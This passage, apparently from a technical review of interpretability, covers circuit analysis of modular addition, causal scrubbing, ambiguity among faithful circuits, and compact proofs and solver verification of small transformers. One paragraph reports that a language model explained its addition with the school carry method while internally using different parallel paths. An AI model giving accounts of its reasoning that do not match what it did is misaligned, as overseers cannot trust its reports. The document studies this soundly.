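\text{Pizza:}\quad & \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))
\end{aligned}$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the pairs have different sums (8 and 10). The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

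Zhong and colleagues used this weakness as a test. With only one circle left, the network should fail at particular differences between the two numbers, and it did. Its overall accuracy was 32.8 percent and fell to zero at specific values of $a-b$, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. After this intervention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained only about 75 percent.

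Both networks had perfect accuracy, so scoring their answers could not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs and found a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock. Many networks used neither. Only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. So an account of one network's mechanism may not apply to another, even one trained on the same task with almost the same code.

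Even these accounts are in dispute. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and looked at the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the filled disc that the Pizza predicts. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that there is one underlying algorithm.

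Both sides agree that these networks place numbers on circles and give the correct sum the highest score. They disagree about what happens in between, where Nanda and colleagues' ablations were less specific. After three years, researchers still disagree even about a one-layer network with 3,481 possible inputs.

### Scoring an explanation

A faithfulness score puts a number on how well a proposed mechanism matches the network. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the original performance is left. One common version is

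$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where each $L$ is a loss, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled. A score of 100 percent means that the circuit does as well as the whole network.

The result depends on what replaces the ablated parts. Suppose a neuron outputs about 5 on every input, and the next layer subtracts 5. The neuron carries no information, but setting it to zero would disrupt the later layers and make it look important. Replacing its output with its average avoids this problem, but averages remove variation and can still produce activations that never occur in normal use. Resampling uses the part's activation on another randomly chosen input, which keeps the usual range of values and removes only the connection to the current input.

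Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses resampling to test a whole hypothesis. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple computation, matches each step to a part of the network, and then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis allows it. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network trained to output the largest of four numbers attends mostly to the largest and copies it to the output. For the input 12, 55, 3 and 40, what the network copies from the three smaller numbers should hardly matter, so the researcher replaces it with vectors from other inputs. What it copies from the 55 should depend only on the largest number, so the researcher may replace that vector with one from any other input whose largest number is 55. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 55.

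The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements at once. For each important part, it picks a random input that matches the current one on the quantity the part supposedly represents. For each unimportant part, it picks any input. The average loss over many such runs shows how much of the performance the hypothesis accounts for.

Explanations often do worse on this test than their authors expect. Redwood Research tested its account of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. A version covering the final attention heads and some of their inputs recovered 84 to 88 percent of the performance, depending on which inputs it specified, and the full version recovered 72 percent. The full version scored lower because a more specific account allows more replacements. Redwood Research also tested a popular account of induction heads, which are attention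 heads that continue repeated sequences. The simple version recovered only 35 percent, and a more complicated version recovered 86 percent.

A good score still doesn't prove that a hypothesis is right. If the largest number always came last in the test data, causal scrubbing could not distinguish a network that finds the largest number from one that copies the last number. It can also miss parts of the network that suppress a shortcut. On data where the shortcut works, these parts only make the network's output worse, so an account that leaves them out scores better than it should.

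### Choosing between explanations that fit

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to propose a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They were prompted by a case in which the general account from *A Toy Model of Universality* and a later one by Stander and colleagues contradicted each other, yet both seemed valid for the same network.

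They require any valid explanation to be falsifiable and to trace a chain of causes through real parts of the model. For choosing between valid explanations, they consider three virtues the most important. The first is simplicity, which they measure in several ways, for example by the length of the explanation or by the number of things it assumes. Another is fruitfulness, or the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had when they proposed it. The last is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit increases

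$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity.

The modulo-113 account does well by this standard because dropping one of its five frequencies would make it fit much worse, and adding another would make it longer with little or no improvement in fit. The Pizza account was fruitful because it predicted where a network with one circle would fail.

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws, and explanations that unify many observations. Their checklist is useful and stricter than a faithfulness score alone. But it doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation, and they acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. In a dispute like the one over Clock and Pizza, each side could probably claim that its explanation has some of the virtues.

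### Many circuits, one behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the trouble with relying on faithfulness using a tiny system. The system copies a bit $X$ into two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1 and 0 otherwise. If a researcher sets $B$ to zero, the output still equals $X$, so the circuit consisting of $A$ alone is perfectly faithful. The same is true of $B$ alone and of both nodes together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ alone and $B$ alone, and neither describes the real system, which uses both.

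Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ties are by testing every circuit in networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

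They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. To test a match, they transplanted the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate value and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Two different algorithms for XOR both passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for explanations that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

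These counts somewhat overstate the problem. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small random noise that Méloux and colleagues sometimes added. A circuit therefore needs to get only four answers right, and a randomly chosen function of two bits would do so one time in 16. A circuit for addition modulo 113 has to pass a far harder test. Many of the competing explanations also describe the same algorithm in slightly different parts of the network. But the problem isn't limited to logic gates, because Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

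Larger networks may inevitably contain several circuits that explain a behaviour equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. Forty components have about a trillion subsets, so many subsets must have nearly the same total effect on the output. If the network's answer scores well above the alternatives, the small differences between these subsets won't change it.

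### Misleading patches and changing datasets

Patching can also point to a part that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer contains two values, $x$ and $y$. The value $x$ is 1 on one input and −1 on another, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read $y$, but it is 0 on every normal input. A researcher patches the diagonal direction, in which $x$ and $y$ increase together, from the first run into the second. This changes the pair from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and because $y$ is no longer 0, the output changes. The researcher may conclude that this direction carries the information, although the network normally produces its answers in some other way.

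Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute about dormant pathways of this kind. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching can activate these pathways and give a false picture of the mechanism. Defenders of one patching method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. That reply is reasonable for steering a model, but it helps much less with certification, because a certificate has to hold when the model runs without patching.

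The circuit researchers find also depends on the examples they use. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that circuits found from different variants of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit from one variant can do poorly on another. Mixing the examples may not expose the problem, because a circuit that contains two mechanisms can still score well. The paper therefore groups examples that the model seems to process in similar ways and looks for a circuit in each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses, which seems wise.

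The analyst's choices also affect the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation. It varies seven such choices, all defensible, and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), by contrast, varies the inputs while keeping the task fixed, and finds structurally different circuits that are interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

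These results are compatible because one study varied the method and the other varied the inputs. The ambiguity is fairly harmless if the circuits are interchangeable, but otherwise a company could choose which explanation to give a regulator by choosing its ablation method.

### What would narrow the field

When several explanations of a network all make correct predictions, it would be safer to look for inputs on which they differ, and run the network on those inputs, than to accept them all. Physicists do accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention as a possible parallel. But those theories agree on every experiment, while two circuits that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on others.

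Researchers can also require more interventions. In the example with nodes $A$ and $B$, setting $B$ to 1 when the input is 0 makes the real system output 1, but the circuit with $A$ alone still outputs 0, so it fails. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that such single-node interventions rule out every circuit except the one with both nodes. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend stricter criteria from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Under those criteria, researchers must also justify leaving parts out. Geiger (2025) uses the theory to describe patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis in the same terms, which makes claims based on them easier to compare. However, testing every combination of interventions is impossible in a large network.

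Ambiguity may also vary between answers. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Researchers could therefore report the model's confidence along with the circuit, with little extra work.

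### Language models

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually split their activations into features, patterns that more often have a single recognisable meaning. In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To make one, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with an approximation built from features, then trace how the features influence one another on a single prompt. They test the graph by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

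"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that a model added 36 and 59 using two main paths in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the method taught at school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately. One example can't show how often a model's description differs from its mechanism, but it is enough to make such descriptions poor evidence of the mechanism.

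Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this is not a success rate for language models in general. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so to explain a capability such as two-digit addition, researchers would have to show that the model uses the same paths for other sums.

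Some researchers have given up on faithful explanations of large models. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing, later commented that the method mainly contributed negative results, which led his team to stop interpretability research within months. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. Someone replied that the account of how a network does modular addition held up quite well under causal scrubbing, but this fits his view because that network is a toy. Shlegeris recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how much they help with a practical task.

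Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran a test of this sort. Their automated system finds unexpected behaviour in language models and then edits the prompts to see what causes it. They asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Some agents had tools that read the model's activations, and others had only the transcript. Both groups were equally accurate. The tools' readings may still have been accurate, since a transcript often reveals much about why a model answered as it did. But a tool that doesn't improve on predictions made from the transcript alone has not yet met Sharkey and colleagues' practical standard, on which understanding a network means being able to predict or control it better.

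## Turning a mechanism into a proof

An explanation can do well in ablation tests partly by luck, if the researcher happened to try easy inputs or replace the ablated parts with harmless values. A proof based on the explanation has to hold for every input in the specification and every value that the unexplained parts could take. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs of this kind for the max-of-four networks. Running a network on every input already proves its accuracy, so they wanted to know whether understanding the mechanism could make a proof shorter.

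### How the network finds the largest number

Each network trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs. The separate weight matrices are hard to read, but multiplying them together gives three tables of 64 rows and 64 columns that are much easier to interpret:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{attention table} &= E_{\text{last}}\,QK^{T}E_{\text{avg}}^{T}/\sqrt{d} \\
\text{copying table} &= E_{\text{avg}}\,VOU \\
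\text{direct table} &= E_{\text{last}}\,U
\end{aligned}$$

Here $E_{\text{last}}$ is the embedding matrix with the vector for the last position added to every row, and $E_{\text{avg}}$ is the same matrix with the average position vector added instead. The network outputs its answer at the last position, so the attention table has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The copying table shows how much full attention to a number would add to the logit of each answer. The direct table shows what the last number adds to each logit without passing through attention. Two much smaller tables contain the remaining effects of position.

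The rows of the attention table are nearly identical, so the last number hardly affects where the network attends. Along each row, the score rises by about 1.236 each time the number read increases by 1. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a number gets about $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$ times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. The number 55 gets more than 100 million times as much attention as 40 when the input is 12, 55, 3 and 40.

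In the copying table, the entry that links a number to itself is on average 21.7 higher than the other entries, so the network mostly outputs whatever it attends to. The entries of the direct table have an average size of only 2.5, and the position effects are smaller still. When Gross and colleagues set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

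Given this mechanism, the network should struggle with inputs such as one 55 and three 54s. Here 55 gets about 53 percent of the attention and the three 54s share the other 47 percent. With the average figures above, the logit for 55 is then only about 1.5 higher than the logit for 54, and the direct table could reverse the order. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, where a number's own entry is often not the highest in its row. The network is therefore weak on inputs whose four numbers are all below 7, but such inputs are too few to account for most of the errors.

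### A program and an argument

Each proof consists of a program $C$ and a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and calculates a number. The argument establishes that, for any weights $M'$ in this architecture, the number is never higher than the network's true average score:

$$C(M') \le \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\left[f(l, M'(t))\right]$$

To certify a network $M$, one runs the program $C$ on its weights to get the claim's bound, $b = C(M)$. The proof consists of the argument and a record of the calculation. Because the argument is short compared with the weights, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

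A program that always returns zero is valid but useless, and one that runs the network on every input is also valid, and exact, but slow. The explanation of the mechanism helps in writing the interesting programs, which are more informative than the first and faster than the second.

Because the argument covers all possible weights, a mistaken explanation cannot produce a false certificate. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that a network attends mostly to the largest number, and writes a program that works well only for networks that do. The program will return a low bound for this network, but the bound will still be true. This is an advantage over a faithfulness score, which can be high even when the explanation is wrong.

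The certificates have one gap. The theorems are about real numbers, but computers round their results. Gross and colleagues leave the rounding errors to future work and expect that existing methods can bound them.

### Worst-case ablation

A proof needs a stricter kind of ablation than circuit analysis does, one that sets each unexplained part to whichever of its possible values most harms the correct answer. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal (worst-case) ablation. If the network still answers correctly, it must also answer correctly with the parts' real values.

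Suppose that copying puts the logit for 55 at least 20 above every other logit, and that the last number can shift any logit by at most 2.5 in either direction. Worst-case ablation assumes that the last number lowers the logit for 55 by 2.5 and raises a rival's by 2.5, which still leaves a lead of at least 15. This single check covers every possible last number, so the proof doesn't have to check each one separately. If copying gives a lead of only 1.5, the same assumption turns it into a deficit of 3.5. The proof then has to count the input as a failure even if the network gets it right, so it certifies a lower accuracy.

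### Three distinct numbers are enough

The cubic proof, so called because its cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, keeps the three large tables intact but avoids checking every combination of inputs. Consider some wrong answer, and let $v_i$ be the amount by which attention to the $i$-th number favours this answer over the right one. If $a_i$ is the attention score, the wrong answer's total advantage from attention is

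$$\frac{\sum_i v_i e^{a_i}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}}$$

The network is right if this is still negative after adding the direct contribution, for every wrong answer.

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the simplest bound assumes that all the attention goes to the most harmful number. This bound certifies an accuracy of zero, because a network that ignores the largest number will give the wrong answer. A useful proof has to account for the connection between a number's size and the attention it gets.

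Gross and colleagues do this with a convexity theorem. Take the input 12, 55, 3 and 40 again, and compare it with two simpler inputs:

- 12, 55, 12 and 40
- 3, 55, 3 and 40

Write the wrong answer's advantage on these simpler inputs as $N_{12}/D_{12}$ and $N_3/D_3$. If we ignore position for the moment, its advantage on the original input is

$$\frac{N_{12}+N_3}{D_{12}+D_3}$$

because the original has one 12 and one 3 where the simpler inputs have two of each. Adding numerators and denominators in this way always gives a value between the two fractions, as long as the denominators are positive. For example, 1/2 and 3/4 give 4/6. The direct contribution is the same for all three inputs, since they all end in 40. So if the network gets both simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right.

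Repeating this step reduces any input to pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The full theorem also covers the order of the numbers. Its proof assumes the worst order for attention and, separately, the worst effect of position on the logits.

For the max-of-four networks, this leaves about 179,000 cases to check, roughly 94 times fewer than the number of inputs. Suppose the largest number is 55, the last is 40, and the other three places contain one 55 and two smaller numbers. There are three places for the 55 and 55 × 55 choices for the smaller numbers, so 9,075 inputs fit this description. The program covers them with 55 checks, one for each possible smaller number. If one number fails its check, the program certifies only 3 × 54 × 54 = 8,748 inputs. It leaves out the 327 that contain the failed number, including any that the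 network gets right.

The program also calculates the tables only once and then looks up their entries, so each check takes little computation. It needs about $2^{25}$ operations in total, or 34 million, compared with an estimated $2^{47}$ for running the network on every input. It certifies an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent, 4.6 percentage points below the true figure.

The proof saves much more computation on longer inputs. Running a network on every possible sequence of 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, around $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. For networks trained on such sequences, the cubic proof certified 88.4 percent on average in under two minutes. It certified 94.1 percent for sequences of five numbers and 91.4 percent for sequences of ten.

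### Avoiding triples

Cubic running time is fine for a vocabulary of 64 tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000 has over 100 trillion triples, compared with 2.5 billion pairs. Gross and colleagues therefore also wrote sub-cubic proofs, which avoid going through every combination of three numbers and rely much more on the explanation.

One step relies on attention falling steeply as numbers get smaller. The program chooses a gap and considers only inputs in which every number is either equal to the largest or at least that far below it. Numbers that far below get so little attention that the program can assume the most harmful copying behaviour for all of them at once. Three smaller numbers together get at most about 0.6 percent of the attention if the gap is 5, but could get 20 percent if it is 2.

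The drawback is that the proof counts all other inputs as failures. A gap of 2 excludes every input that contains a number exactly one below the largest, or 6 percent of all inputs. A gap of 5 would exclude 23 percent. The program can use different gaps for different cases, but the same trade-off applies to each.

Another step handles sums whose terms depend on different pairs of numbers. Suppose we need the lowest possible value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ but can't afford to try every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. Let the functions have these values:

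| | $y=1$ | $y=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f$, with $x=1$ | 10 | 0 |
| $f$, with $x=2$ | 11 | 1 |
| $g$, with $z=1$ | 0 | 10 |
| $g$, with $z=2$ | 2 | 14 |

The true minimum is 10. If we minimise $f$ and $g$ separately, we get 0 + 0 = 0, which is far too low because it uses $y=2$ for $f$ and $y=1$ for $g$. The "mean+diff trick" splits $g$ into its average over $z$ and what is left over:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f+g] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)] + \min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)]$$

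The averages $\bar g$ are 1 for $y=1$ and 12 for $y=2$. The first minimum on the right is then 10 + 1 = 11, and the second is −2, so the bound is 9. This is much closer to 10, and no step involves more than two variables.

The trick works well when $g$ depends mostly on $y$ and only slightly on $z$. The direct table meets this condition because its effect on each answer hardly depends on the last number. Someone who had not studied the network would not know which variable to average over.

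With this trick, the sub-cubic proof certifies an average bound of 70.2 percent in about $2^{21}$ (2 million) operations. Without it, the bound drops to 34.9 percent for about the same number of operations.

### The same budget spent on random samples

Testing random inputs would give a higher accuracy bound than the proofs for the same amount of computation. One run of a max-of-four network takes about 50,000 arithmetic operations if we count the matrix multiplications in its formula. The computation used for the cubic proof would be enough to test about 670 random inputs. If the network got them all right, a tester could claim an accuracy of at least 99.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, and a single error would only reduce this to 99.3 percent. The computation used for the sub-cubic proof would be enough for about 42 inputs, which would support a claim of at least 93 percent, at the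 same confidence, if there were no errors.

This comparison depends on how one counts operations. Gross and colleagues estimate that the full check takes $2^{47}$ operations, or about 8 million per input. At that rate, the cubic budget allows four samples, and four correct answers support a claim of only 47 percent accuracy. But the lower count seems fairer, since nothing in the network's formula requires millions of operations per input. Under that count, checking every input would also take fewer operations, about $2^{40}$.

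So these proofs are a poor way to estimate average accuracy, but they avoid the 5 percent risk of an unlucky sample that a tester accepts. They also certify inputs in groups, according to the largest number, the last number, and how many numbers are smaller than the largest. If the network later gets a different mixture of the same inputs, one can reweight the groups to get a valid bound for the new mixture. A sample of 670 would probably contain no inputs with all four numbers below 7, and so would provide no evidence about the network's accuracy on them.

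### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues ran 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks, producing more than 15,000 certificates to compare. One strategy checks every input, and another is the cubic proof. The other 100 are sub-cubic and combine different ways of simplifying the tables and bounding the errors.

They measure how much a proof relies on understanding by counting its unexplained dimensions, the free values one would still need to know to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Checking every input assumes nothing, so it leaves 64 logits to find for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof assumes only that the network's behaviour follows from its five tables, which have 12,800 entries in total, or about $2^{14}$.

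| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention table reduced to its main pattern | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ | 67.5% |
| The same, with the cheapest bound on the error | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ | 31.6% |

Their first finding is that shorter proofs require more understanding of the network. Across the strategies, proofs with fewer operations tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Part of this correlation is built in, because a proof has to go through whatever it doesn't explain, which takes operations. The measure is also rather crude. The cubic proof has 12,800 unexplained values, more than the network's 8,320 weights, because it treats the tables as arbitrary even though they are products of smaller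 matrices.

The evidence about particular parts of the network is more convincing. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound the copying table with little computation, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies 64 numbers through vectors of only 32 values. Proofs can also provide some understanding. When they replaced each row of the direct table with the average row, the bound changed little, which shows that the last number matters little there. But they concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

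The second finding is that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. They compared networks using the same proof strategy. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the attention table with its single strongest pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Singular value decomposition, which splits a table into patterns in order of strength, shows how good this approximation is. The strongest pattern was on average about 620 times as strong as the next, and the proof could certify more of the true accuracy for networks where this ratio was higher.

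For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted line was

$$\frac{b}{\text{true accuracy}} = 0.00020\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2} + 0.44$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the strengths of the two strongest patterns. If the ratio rises from 500 to 750, the certified share of the accuracy increases by about five percentage points. The ratio accounted for 41 percent of the variation between networks. In networks trained on longer sequences or larger vocabularies, it accounted for between 22 and 42 percent. The effect is therefore real but moderate, and so far it comes from one kind of network.

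Among proofs of similar length, a more faithful explanation improves the bound, yet the proofs in the table that use the most understanding have some of the worst bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses in the combined data. Shorter proofs simplify the network more, and each simplification discards details that affect its answers. This weakens the bound, and an explanation can only partly prevent that.

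### Small errors that add up

The weakest bounds in the table come from a problem that is likely to be worse in larger networks. A proof that reduces the attention table to its main pattern has to bound what it leaves out. This remainder is tiny compared with the main pattern and has no visible structure, so Gross and colleagues call it structureless. It is hard to prove that the remainder is small without calculating the whole attention table.

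The attention table is a product of four matrices. One can split each matrix into a main part and a small error and work out how the errors combine, but a worst-case argument has to assume that they all push in the same harmful direction. To see what this costs, take a row vector and a matrix:

$$\mathbf{a} = (1,\,-1), \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their product is $(0, 0)$, because the two threes cancel, so the difference between its entries is zero. Gross and colleagues use a method that needs less computation in many of their proofs. Instead of computing the product, it adds up the largest difference in each row of $B$, weighted by the size of the matching entry in $\mathbf{a}$. This gives a bound of 3 + 3 = 6, which is valid but doesn't account for the cancellation, because the method ignores the minus sign.

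In the real network, each entry of the attention table is a sum over $32^3$ = 32,768 paths through the matrices. If every path contributed an error of size 1 with a random sign, most errors would cancel and the total would typically be about 181, but the worst-case total is 32,768. Gross and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. When they simplified each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was trivial. Simplifying the direct table with singular value decomposition alone did even worse, certifying only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. Their other tricks raised that bound to 63.3 percent.

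They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up in a network. If so, understanding the mechanism better won't solve the problem. The proof would still need a reason why thousands of unrelated small errors don't add up to a large one, and there may be none except that this would be very unlikely. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

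Depth makes this harder because each layer can magnify the errors from the layer before. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which outlines a compact proof for language models, bounds the error $\varepsilon_l$ after layer $l$ by

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $\delta_l$ is the new error in that layer and $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01. If $K_l$ is 1, the bound after 30 layers is 0.3. If $K_l$ is 2, it is about 10 after ten layers and over 10 million after 30.

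The true error may be far smaller, since a layer rarely magnifies every difference as much as it can. But a transformer layer adds its result to its input, so simple arguments usually give a $K_l$ above 1. A proof for a deep network would need to show that errors shrink or cancel from layer to layer.

### Other tasks and larger networks

In 2024 Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to networks that learn group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining its members, such as the hours on a clock under addition or the rotations and reflections of a square. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a more detailed explanation of these networks gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. This extends the second finding from the max-of-four networks to a different task.

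Turning explanations into proofs also offers a way to settle disputes between them. Wu and colleagues noticed two incompatible explanations of one network, and this conflict later led Ayonrinde and Jaburi to draw up their list of explanatory virtues. If each side turns its explanation into a proof of about the same length, the explanation with the tighter bound captures more of what the network does. This comparison is clearer than one based on faithfulness scores, which depend on the choice of ablation. It is still not conclusive, because a weak bound may only mean that nobody has found the best proof from that explanation.

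Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four approaches to interpretability against their list of virtues and found compact proofs promising because such proofs take account of many of them. Proof length, for instance, is a definite measure of simplicity. Jaburi had contributed part of a proof to Gross and colleagues' paper, so the judgement isn't entirely independent, though the reasons for it are sound.

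Yip and colleagues extended the approach to MLP layers in 2024. The max-of-four networks have no MLP layers, which makes them unusually easy to split into tables. An MLP neuron adds up its inputs before applying ReLU, so one can't calculate the effect of each input separately and add the results. For example, inputs of 3 and −2 together give ReLU(1) = 1, but separately they give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3 + 0 = 3.

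*Interactions between crosscoder features* is mainly about errors of this kind. A crosscoder is trained to describe a model's activations in many layers with a single list of features. If a general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof, researchers would not have to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. The proposed procedure follows the features from layer to layer and, at each MLP neuron, treats the feature with the largest effect as if it acted alone. The effects of the other features count as error.

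In a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for about 30 percent of the total effect at a neuron, on average. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60 percent, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the activations almost as well. In one middle layer, when each neuron could use only its largest feature, an ordinary crosscoder kept 10 percent of its performance, while one trained with the penalty kept 63 percent.

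These improvements are large, but they don't yet yield a certificate for the model. The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole network. The features also work less well in later layers. Even with all of them in place, the crosscoder recovered over 90 percent of performance in the first layer but only 13 percent in the last.

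## Verifying a network with solvers

Writing a compact proof about a network requires understanding the network quite well, but using a solver does not. A solver is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the outputs, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or to find a counterexample. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the solver can't try them all. It calculates limits on what each neuron can output, and where those limits are too loose, it divides the problem into cases.

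### Intervals and cases

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1), \qquad y = h_2 - h_1$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Interval propagation computes lower and upper bounds on the network's values, one layer at a time. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so $y$ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The upper bound is above 1.5, so the proof fails even though the property is true.

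The bound is loose because it takes the worst case for each neuron separately, even though both neurons depend on the same $x$. $y$ can reach 2 only if $h_2 = 2$, which requires $x = 1$, and $h_1 = 0$, which requires $x \le 0$.

Splitting on the sign of the first neuron's input removes the problem:

- If $x \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = x + 1$, which is at most 1.
- If $x \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x$ and $y = (x+1) - x = 1$.

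Both cases stay below 1.5, which completes the proof. The second neuron needs no split because $x+1$ is never negative in this region. Once the solver has fixed the sign at every neuron, the network is a linear formula whose largest value is easy to find.

This method, branch and bound, can become very slow, because every neuron of uncertain sign may double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons can produce a billion. Solvers therefore put a lot of effort into better bounds. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, two straight lines enclose its output:

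$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Unlike intervals, the lines are functions of the input. In the example, setting $\alpha = 1$ gives $h_1 \ge x$, so $y \le (x+1) - x = 1$ without any splitting. α,β-CROWN, a leading solver, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound, and splits only if the bound is still too loose.

### The worst case is hard

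Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

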